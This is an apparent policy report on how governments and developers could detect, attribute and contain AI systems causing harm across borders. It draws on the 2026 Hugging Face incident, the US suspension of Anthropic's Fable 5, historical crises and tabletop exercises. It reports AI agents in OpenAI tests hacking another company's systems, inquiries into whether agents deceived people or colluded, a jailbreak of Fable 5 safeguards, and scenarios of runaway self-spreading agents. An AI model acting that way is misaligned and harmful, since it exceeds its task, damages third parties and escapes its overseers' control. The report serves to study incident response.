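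*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI redacted parts of their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they identified. OpenAI had asked for the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of May, June and 5 July came before those dates.

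The investigators published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. That was quick for a 91-page study, but much too slow for a government deciding whether to retaliate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether something in their training caused the behaviour. METR expects these could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

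In an emergency, the first investigation could cover four facts: which model was involved, what task it had, whether a person told it to attack, and whether it is still running. An inspector with access to the original records might establish these in a day or two. A government that distrusts American companies would probably want to choose the inspector, or at least compare the findings with records from its own networks.

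### How far these cases are a guide

These four cases are public because a company or a victim disclosed them. Developers may have dealt with others quickly and in private, and probably haven't noticed some. The average delay in the disclosed cases would therefore be a poor estimate of the typical delay. Both cases with detailed timelines also involve OpenAI, and another developer's monitoring could be better or worse.

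The known incidents came mostly from developers' own tests, which could make them either easier or harder to detect than an attack by a customer. OpenAI had complete records of its test runs and no customer's privacy to protect, but it had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran its product monitoring on a sample of the Hugging Face activity, it found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI did this check itself, with the benefit of hindsight, and a criminal would try harder than these agents to hide from the developer.

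The damage was also limited. A hospital that loses its patient records will notice within minutes, so an attack that causes visible harm is unlikely to go unnoticed for 54 days, as the Medicare breach did. Learning whose agent was responsible could still take days, so the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack are a better guide to the likely delay in a serious emergency.

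### What this means for the four positions

The Medicare case is the strongest evidence for national reporting duties, because a short deadline and a proper contact could have removed more than a month of delay. The Hugging Face case supports a broader duty that covers internal tests and near misses. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the takeover of its server within 24 hours of discovering it on 5 July, a regulator would have learned of it roughly five days before the attack. The regulator couldn't have warned Hugging Face, because nobody knew it would be the target, but could have questioned whether the tests should resume. Based on the public dates, the Anthropic and Google cases also support a reporting duty, because in both the company took months to inform the public.

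None of these cases shows a direct channel between the United States and China in use, but the Hugging Face attack suggests how one could fail. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called Washington on 16 July. American officials might have asked OpenAI, and OpenAI could have replied in good faith that it knew nothing. If Washington had passed that on as a denial and then admitted the truth four days later, it would have looked as if it had lied. The officials would have done better to say that they did not know yet and were asking every major developer to check.

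The Medicare case somewhat supports a treaty, since no international rule obliged anyone in the United States to warn Australia. A duty only on the US government would have achieved little if OpenAI hadn't told the government about the incident. Still, a duty on every developer's home government would be more useful to small countries, whose leaders might not be able to complain to Altman personally, as Albanese did.

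The evidence on existing bodies is mixed. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the attacker through ordinary cooperation between security teams, without any new institution. But Services Australia received the report of an intrusion by a foreign company's agent in an ordinary inbox and handled it as a routine tip about a software flaw. If OpenAI had written to the Australian Signals Directorate at the same time, that agency, which has the right specialists, would have known five days sooner. That is a reason to give developers a list of emergency contacts and require them to use it.

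Any of the four approaches could also include a way for victims to ask developers whether an attack came from their systems. A CERT would send the same few technical traces to every large developer, and each would have to search its logs and answer within hours. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI using credentials, a server name and an account name, none of which reveals how a model works. If OpenAI had received those details on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, it could have recognised its server up to four days earlier.

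## Who can stop an AI system that is causing harm abroad

Once responders know which model is behind an attack, its developer can usually stop the attack within hours if the model is closed, and the developer's home government may be able to order it to. A government whose hospitals are under attack from abroad can protect its own networks, but for anything else it mostly has to ask for help. If the attackers use an open-weight or stolen model, the response is mostly protecting the targets.

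### The means of containment

The speeds in the table are rough and assume that responders already know which account, computer or software flaw to act on.

| Means | Who controls it | Speed | What it can break | Works on an open-weight or stolen model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Minutes | A genuine customer's work, if attackers stole its login | No |
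| Filter out one kind of request | Developer | Days to weeks | Some legitimate requests | No |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, sometimes on its government's order | Hours | Every service built on the model | No |
| Cut off cloud computers | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Anything else the customer runs there | Yes, if the attackers rent computers |
| Block network traffic | Victim or internet providers | Minutes at one site, longer for a country | Legitimate connections, such as remote maintenance | Yes |
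| Patch the targets | Software makers and victims | Hours to months | Services that must stop during the update | Yes, for that flaw |

Suspending an account is normally the first thing to try because it does the least damage to other customers. Anthropic suspended the accounts of the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. But attackers can return under another name or move to another developer, and programs they already installed on a victim's computers may keep running.

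Withdrawing the model also stops attackers whom nobody has identified, but it takes the model away from defenders too. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, who use it to find and fix security flaws. If a power company's engineers were using such a model to find out how the attackers got in, withdrawing it would slow the repairs.

A cloud provider can cut off the computers that attackers rent from it, which works whatever model they are running. But the provider may not know what its customer is doing until somebody sends it an address or an account name. Attackers can also spread their work across several providers in different countries.

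Victims can block traffic and patch their systems without knowing who is attacking them. Hugging Face had removed OpenAI's agents from its systems at least four days before either company knew whose they were. Disconnecting is harder for a hospital, which may lose its links to laboratories and pharmacies. Patching can take longer, because the software maker has to write the patch and a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it.

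### When nobody can withdraw the model

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, down from the 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months. Claude Mythos Preview first completed the simulated network takeover in April 2026. If the four-month lag held for that task, a model able to do the same would have been available for anyone to download by about August. The lag may differ between skills, so the real date could be earlier or later.

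A plan that relies on developers would therefore work against a new ability for only about four months, until attackers could get it from an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Governments should still include developers in their plans, because the newest closed models will continue to have abilities that open-weight models lack, and many attackers will use whatever is convenient. The 2025 espionage group used Claude Code even though open-weight models were available.

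Thieves who copy a closed model's parameters can run it on their own computers the same day. The developer could still help defenders by telling them what the model is good at, or by running its own copy against a replica of the victim's network to find the weak points first.

Open weights also have an advantage in an emergency. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it even if a foreign company or government withdraws another model.

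### What an affected government can order

In the earlier example, the developer is in country C and the victims are in A and B. B's government can give orders to its own hospitals, internet providers and data centres. It can also fine the developer if the developer does business in B, or ban the model there. But a ban would cut off B's own users while attackers in other countries kept their access. To end the attackers' access, B needs the developer to agree to cut them off or C's government to order the developer to do so.

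B may also want the model to stay available. If its banks use the same model to check payments for fraud, a shutdown could halt payments across the country while its hospitals are already in trouble. A and B might then ask the developer for opposite things. Suspending the attackers' accounts would avoid this conflict, but the developer may be unable to find all of them.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

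The closest real case began at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

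Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which is from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that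 finding, but if it is right, the shutdown took the model away from its customers without removing the ability that worried officials.

On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, so some American defenders got the tool back before foreign ones.

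Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. European companies and public authorities were already using the two models, according to Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing a Danish television report. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in Britain had been testing the technology, according to *«Զարթոնքի կոչ». Եվրոպան արձագանքում է Anthropic-ի կողմից իր Fable 5* (2026) on the Armenian site mitk.am. The European Commission responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

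The damage was probably small because few services would have come to depend on a model within three days, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older ones. A model that hospitals had used for two years would be harder to replace. Companies may not know which of their systems use it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look for internal tools that called the models indirectly or switched to the newest version automatically.

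The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model quickly. It is much weaker evidence about stopping harm abroad, since no attack was under way and the order was meant to deny foreigners access, not to protect them. The order would not have covered an American criminal using Fable 5 to attack a French hospital. He would have lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from the rest.

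### Whether the order was legal

The US government's legal power to do this is uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries but applied the order to foreigners from all countries.

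The essay also gives reasons to doubt that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The user receives text, not the model's parameters or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the rules treat finished software differently from its source code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the software. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

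Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is less sceptical and finds the legal authority plausible. His larger objection, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the United States has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal framework for using it. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for the missing rules in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access.

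The department acted without a formal interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping the review saved time, but health and banking officials had no formal chance to say what would stop working.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, would give the US government a clearer power. It would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If officials had to wait for a catastrophe, the order would come too late to contain much of the harm. A foreign government would still have to persuade Washington to use the power.

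The US government can sometimes get an American AI company to act without a legal order. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the administration at the government's request, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Few other governments have that much influence over an American company, so the best option for a victim abroad may be to ask the US government to intervene.

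### Commitments made in advance

In June, Anthropic, its customers and foreign governments had to work out their responses after the order arrived. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they should compare plans beforehand. Developers' safety policies describe when developers will tighten their own safeguards, but include little about what cloud providers, hospitals or governments should do if those safeguards fail.

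One proposal is a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what money or staff it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

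Suppose AI agents are attacking hospitals. The developer plans to withdraw the model within one hour of a confirmed report. A hospital that uses the same model to schedule operations has filed a plan to switch to paper within four hours. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the hospital without a working schedule for three hours. The developer could agree to suspend accounts first, or the hospital could keep a second model ready.

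To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Somebody would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, which could lead to long disputes.

Part of his case for the registry rests on experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a disaster, and cooperation collapses when they don't know how much is enough. This evidence supports the registry only indirectly, because knowing what other companies plan would not reveal how dangerous a model is. The practical argument is stronger, since conflicts between plans are much easier to fix before an emergency. Companies may still resist, because a public trigger limits their freedom to decide later. The proposal also leaves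 open which country's authority would hold the plans. A registry in Washington would not help a hospital in Warsaw unless the hospital could file a plan there and learn what the developer intended to do.

Anthropic is drafting a narrower arrangement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, on four questions:

- How much does it add to what attackers can already do with other tools?
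- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to use?
- How easily can others find it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if, as Anthropic reports, weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the department could at least have argued about the same measurements. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. But Anthropic would judge the severity itself, and the scale does not cover runaway agents or stolen models.

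Affected countries could also write commitments into contracts. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that Europe secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. A contract could require that essential services have a tested replacement, but it would not override an order from the US government.

### A drill for withdrawal and recovery

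Miotti's *Taking control*, written before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, proposed that regulators regularly rehearse using a "kill switch" and time how long it took to stop a training run or withdraw a model. He wanted a new multinational institution to run the system. The June order showed that withdrawal can be quick even without such an institution, so a drill today should also test who may request a withdrawal and how services that depend on the model would cope.

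The organisers could run one in four stages, with harmless test accounts and volunteers from real hospitals:

1. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, country A's CERT asks a developer in country C to suspend accounts that are supposedly attacking a hospital.
2. The developer is told not to answer, so A asks C's government for help. Officials there must name the law they would use and the person who can sign the order.
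3. The developer withdraws the model from the volunteers. A hospital in country B works for a day with its replacement, keeping the original ready in case patients are at risk.
4. The attackers switch to an open-weight model on rented computers in country D. The responders must find the cloud provider and protect the remaining targets.

The four positions make different assumptions about these stages:

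| Position | What it assumes about containment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| National duties first | The developer's government has the power to stop a model and will use it for foreign victims | C's officials cannot find a law that applies, or refuse because no one in C is in danger |
| US-China channel | The developer is in one of the two countries and still controls the model | The response stalls at stage 4, because neither government can give orders in D |
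| UN mechanism or treaty | Governments that promise to help can make companies comply | C accepts that it has a duty but has no domestic law to carry it out |
| Existing bodies and allies | Companies will act on a request from a CERT they trust | The developer cannot verify the caller, or waits for its lawyers |

The drill should continue until the hospital has its original model back. Participants would have to agree on who decides whether the model is safe to restore and what evidence is required. The four members of Congress were still asking these questions six days after the June order.

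## Whether states share information and help each other in an emergency

A government may know about a dangerous AI system and have the power to stop it, yet keep quiet or refuse to help victims abroad. No AI incident has been serious enough to show how often that would happen. The best evidence comes from other fields, where governments have tended to disclose a problem late if they could hide it, and to help each other most readily when they were in danger themselves. Exercises with AI scenarios show where officials get stuck, but provide very little evidence of whether rival states would cooperate.

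### Four past emergencies

| Emergency | When the first government knew | How others found out | Who helped | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 26 April | Swedish instruments detected radiation on 28 April | A few foreign doctors and experts | Two conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | No single date; lending between banks seized up on 9 August 2007 | Publicly, at about the same time | Central banks lent each other money | The Financial Stability Board, April 2009 |
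| WannaCry, 2017 | 12 May | Their own computers stopped working that day | A lone researcher, security companies and CERTs | National reforms, little international change |
| COVID-19 | Late December 2019 | A public notice in Wuhan on 31 December | Scientists quickly, governments unevenly | Amended health regulations and a Pandemic Agreement, both years later |

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at a Swedish nuclear power station. Swedish experts ruled out a leak at their own plant, saw that the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union and asked Moscow, which announced the accident that evening. The announcement came almost three days after the explosion, and would probably have come later without the Swedish instruments.

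The Soviet government accepted little foreign help. Its diplomats asked in Sweden and West Germany how to put out burning graphite, and it let an American doctor treat some of the injured. But in August its scientists gave a detailed account of the accident to a meeting in Vienna, and on 26 September governments adopted the two nuclear conventions, on early notification and on assistance. Chatham House attributes this partly to the IAEA, which gave Cold War rivals somewhere to negotiate, and partly to a danger that nobody could ignore. The negotiators could also start from voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. Although the guidelines hadn't made Moscow report the accident, they made the conventions much quicker to write.

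States had less to hide in the financial crisis, because anyone could see prices falling and banks in trouble. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds, and the European Central Bank lent banks about €95 billion the same day. European banks also needed dollars, which only the US Federal Reserve can create. In December 2007 the Fed began lending dollars to the European and Swiss central banks, and by the end of October 2008 it had similar arrangements with 14 central banks. Six central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008.

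Self-interest explains much of this generosity. European banks that ran out of dollars would have had to sell American assets, so the Federal Reserve was also protecting its own markets. Cooperation was much weaker where interests differed. On the day of the joint rate cut, Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of a failing Icelandic bank, because British savers had money in it. Most developing countries never received a dollar arrangement, and Chatham House notes that they had little say in the rules that followed.

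WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. These trusts cancelled appointments and procedures, and the attack cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough.

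An independent security researcher halted the spread that evening by buying a web address written into the program. He did not need a government's permission or need to know who the attackers were. The United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea in December, seven months later. If responders had needed to identify the attackers before acting, the attack would have done far more damage.

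Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness in March that could have prevented the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Microsoft said the attackers had used material stolen from the US National Security Agency. If so, the US government knew about the weakness before Microsoft did. Intelligence agencies might similarly keep quiet about a flaw they were exploiting in a foreign AI model.

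Hospitals in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in late December 2019. WHO learned of them on 31 December from a notice by the city's health authority and asked China for confirmation the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the health regulations require an answer within 24 hours. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, so laboratories abroad could start developing tests. But Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split on whether it should.

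Many governments did too little after receiving the warning. Others acted on their own, with dozens restricting travel against WHO's advice at the time. Some of those restrictions may have been sensible, but they showed governments that reporting an outbreak can be expensive. A government that admitted one of its AI developers had lost control of an agent could likewise expect other countries to ban that developer's products.

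Countries were also slow to share supplies. When Italy asked its EU partners for masks in February 2020, none sent any at first, and by late April about 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of medical goods. The official Covid-19 death toll later passed 7 million, and Chatham House cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million deaths above normal levels. Chatham House also finds that the Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in 2025, still has gaps or non-binding wording on access to vaccines and on financing.

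### Whether existing institutions explain the difference

Wilkinson and colleagues studied the last three of these emergencies for Chatham House and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Their main example is the financial crisis, in which central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond. They recommend that governments prepare for an AI crisis in the same way, partly by drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties that negotiators could take up once the political mood changes.

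Three cases are too few to prove much. Chatham House says it chose them for their different levels of impact, how far countries' outcomes depended on one another, and the variety of responses. That is better than choosing only successes, but it means that cases were selected partly by the kind of response, which is closely related to what the study was meant to explain. Chatham House also credits the financial response to four conditions: harm to all the major powers, existing institutions, a cause that experts understood, and officials with the authority to act. Nobody can tell from so few cases which of these mattered most.

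COVID-19 is a counter-example to the rule that states cooperate in an emergency if a strong institution is already in place. WHO had existed since 1948 and had binding regulations, a network of national contacts and years of practice, yet governments mostly acted alone. Chatham House answers that WHO had no means of enforcement and had already been weakened. That description is fair, but if every institution that fails counts as too weak, no case can disprove the rule, and it gives little guidance on which AI bodies are worth strengthening.

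In 2003, WHO had weaker regulations than in 2020, and China concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic for months. Health authorities still stopped the disease by July, after about 8,000 known cases, probably mainly because people with SARS usually infected others only after they were visibly ill. The nature of the threat can therefore matter more than the institution responding to it, and an AI agent that copies itself unnoticed would be more like COVID-19 than SARS.

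The IAEA was 28 years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but it did not get Moscow to warn anyone in the first three days. It then helped governments write two conventions in five months. Much of Chatham House's evidence concerns what governments built after an emergency, rather than how they responded during it. That evidence supports preparing draft agreements and keeping a place to negotiate them. It is weaker support for the idea that an existing body would get a government to disclose an AI emergency in time.

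WannaCry also fits the rule poorly. Chatham House thinks it led to little international change because no institution had jurisdiction. But FIRST and the Budapest Convention had existed for years, and the EU's CSIRTs network had just started work. A simpler explanation is that the attack ended within days and each country could install the necessary updates on its own.

In all four cases it mattered who controlled the remedy. The Federal Reserve could create dollars, and the researcher could buy the web address, so both acted quickly. Masks were scarce, and governments kept them. CERTs would probably share advice on how to isolate a network, since it is easy to give away. But engineers who understand a particular AI model are scarce, and a government that thinks it may be the next victim will want to keep them at home.

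### Exercises with AI in the scenario

Officials have rehearsed AI emergencies several times since 2024, usually in tabletop exercises, in which they discuss an invented crisis in a meeting room.

| Exercise | Participants | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, first of two, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from US agencies, companies and foreign government offices | A security incident involving an AI system |
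| RAND, from spring 2025 | 50 people over four runs | A cyberattack by runaway AI agents |
| RAND, report of April 2026 | 119 people over ten runs | The accidental release of an AI-designed virus |
| RAND Europe, report of July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals use a government-backed model, then an open-weight rival appears |
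| United Nations, May 2026 | Staff of UN bodies and other international organisations | An AI-driven cyber crisis with misinformation |

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND game, called a "Day After" exercise, in which players take the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is behind it. One week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading.

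Players recommended incompatible policies depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a runaway agent was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, some players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

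All four groups thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital once they knew about the agents. They wanted a back channel to China for this purpose that would be set up and used before any crisis, and ready-made plans for approaching other governments. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telecommunications needed to reach those governments.

These findings support the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026, but they cover only the American side. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 50 played advisers to an American president, so nobody played a Chinese official deciding whether to believe a call from Washington.

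*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials faced a different conflict of interest. They played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting the government's own failure and damaging a national asset. The Soviet government had a similar reason to keep quiet about its reactor. Democratic governments may also be tempted to keep quiet if the company at fault is one they have promoted abroad.

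Without a threshold agreed in advance, the officials in the game spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis. They could not test the model themselves, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. In the second part of the game, an open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards appeared, so their influence over the first developer no longer helped much. They also had to consider whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Shamir and colleagues report that the crisis required international cooperation, but that negotiations were too slow to provide it.

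Two more RAND games are relevant to how governments would behave early in a crisis. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) write that players who faced the AI-designed virus ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as their most important need. In a third scenario, about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. In their *Infinite Potential* report on that game, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. A government in a hurry could easily skip consulting its allies.

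CISA's exercises dealt with practical cooperation between companies and officials. According to CISA, the first lasted four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, and its participants included OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that foreign governments' offices also took part. CISA did not say at the time what incident the exercise simulated. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information with companies that use AI in critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims of both exercises but does not report how well the participants did.

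The UN's computing centre (UNICC) held the United Nations exercise in Geneva on 6 May 2026. It divided participants into technical and leadership groups, who had to defend their decisions while malicious activity became harder to distinguish from normal use. UNICC (2026) reports only general lessons, such as the need to make timely decisions as well as detect attacks. The participants worked for international organisations, so the exercise did not test whether governments would help each other.

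In the spring of 2025, the Canadian research institute CIGI and the prime minister's department organised a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends immediate work on the most difficult scenarios but describes its findings as preliminary.

The EU's Cyber Europe 2026 exercise came closer to testing real help across borders. Participants had to respond to ransomware attacks on transport authorities and ticketing services, and to coordinate between technicians, crisis managers and politicians. For the first time in this series of exercises, they also practised calling on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident responders that the EU pays for in advance, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Such a reserve may avoid what happened to Italy in 2020,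 because the responders are already under contract and no neighbour has to give up its own staff. But this one is an EU arrangement, and most of the world's hospitals and power companies are outside the EU.

### What a game can show

A game is good at revealing that something is missing. If experienced officials cannot say which law lets them shut down a data centre, or whom to call in Beijing, one session is enough to show it. Repeating a scenario with different people, as RAND did, also shows which gaps every group notices and which only one does.

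A game cannot show how likely an event is, or what a government would do under real pressure. Players don't face voters, lose money or risk a war. The designers also decide part of the result. Smith and colleagues found that attribution was crucial, but their scenario withheld the attacker's identity and then supplied it after a week. A real investigation might take a day or never finish. Players can also ask for every capability they think of, because they don't have to pay for it. RAND plans to give future players some of these capabilities, such as rapid attribution, and see whether they help.

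Games could provide better evidence about cooperation if officials from several countries played their own governments, each with secret information and a reason to withhold it. The organisers could record when each team shared its information and what persuaded it to. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, some with international partners, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, so some unpublished runs may already have tested this. Officials may still be more open in a game than in a crisis, because the secrets in a game are invented.

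### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 1986 the Soviet government owned the Chernobyl reactor and employed the people who knew what had happened, so once it decided to talk, it could send them to Vienna to explain. In an AI emergency, a government willing to share information may have none, because the evidence belongs to a company. Financial regulators can usually demand a bank's books, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments generally lack the expertise, computing power and legal authority to examine a company's model independently. Notification treaties for AI therefore need national laws that let governments obtain this evidence, whereas the nuclear convention could rely on states that owned or closely licensed their reactors.

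The three-day delay in notifying other countries about Chernobyl was dangerous, but neighbouring governments still had time to test milk and vegetables. WannaCry reached 100 countries within a day, before ministers could have agreed on anything. AI agents could move at least as quickly and, unlike WannaCry, change their methods when defenders block them. For the first day, victims would therefore have to rely mainly on help that doesn't need a political decision. Governments can make more of this help available by authorising their CERTs in advance to share technical evidence with any country under attack, including a rival.

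The most important difference is that Sweden could measure the radiation for itself. Laboratories around the world could also study the coronavirus once they had a sample or its genome, whatever Chinese officials said. An AI system on a developer's computers gives off nothing that another country can measure. Victims can see the attack on their own networks but, as Hugging Face discovered, they may not be able to tell which model is involved or whose it is. Moscow admitted the accident within hours of the Swedish alarm, but a government could conceal an AI accident for much longer.

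Some AI emergencies would be easier for outsiders to investigate. Every computer infected with WannaCry held a copy of the program, so a stranger could analyze it and find its weak point. Similarly, any government with enough computers and skilled staff can download an open-weight model and test what it does.

Governments could build partial substitutes for the Swedish instruments. Shamir and colleagues suggest that they set up independent technical teams that can evaluate a model, and use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. Both measures would help countries with large budgets most. A small country could instead ask several foreign institutes to examine the same evidence, if the developer or its government agreed to release it.

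Blame would also be harder to avoid than in the financial crisis, when banks in many countries had made similar mistakes. Chatham House thinks cooperation is least likely when the origin of a crisis is disputed and governments can blame a particular culprit, as with COVID-19. An AI accident would probably involve one named company in one country, and its rivals might gain if it lost customers. Governments would have one less reason to keep quiet if they agreed not to treat a prompt warning as grounds for sanctions or a ban. Victims could still claim compensation under such an agreement.
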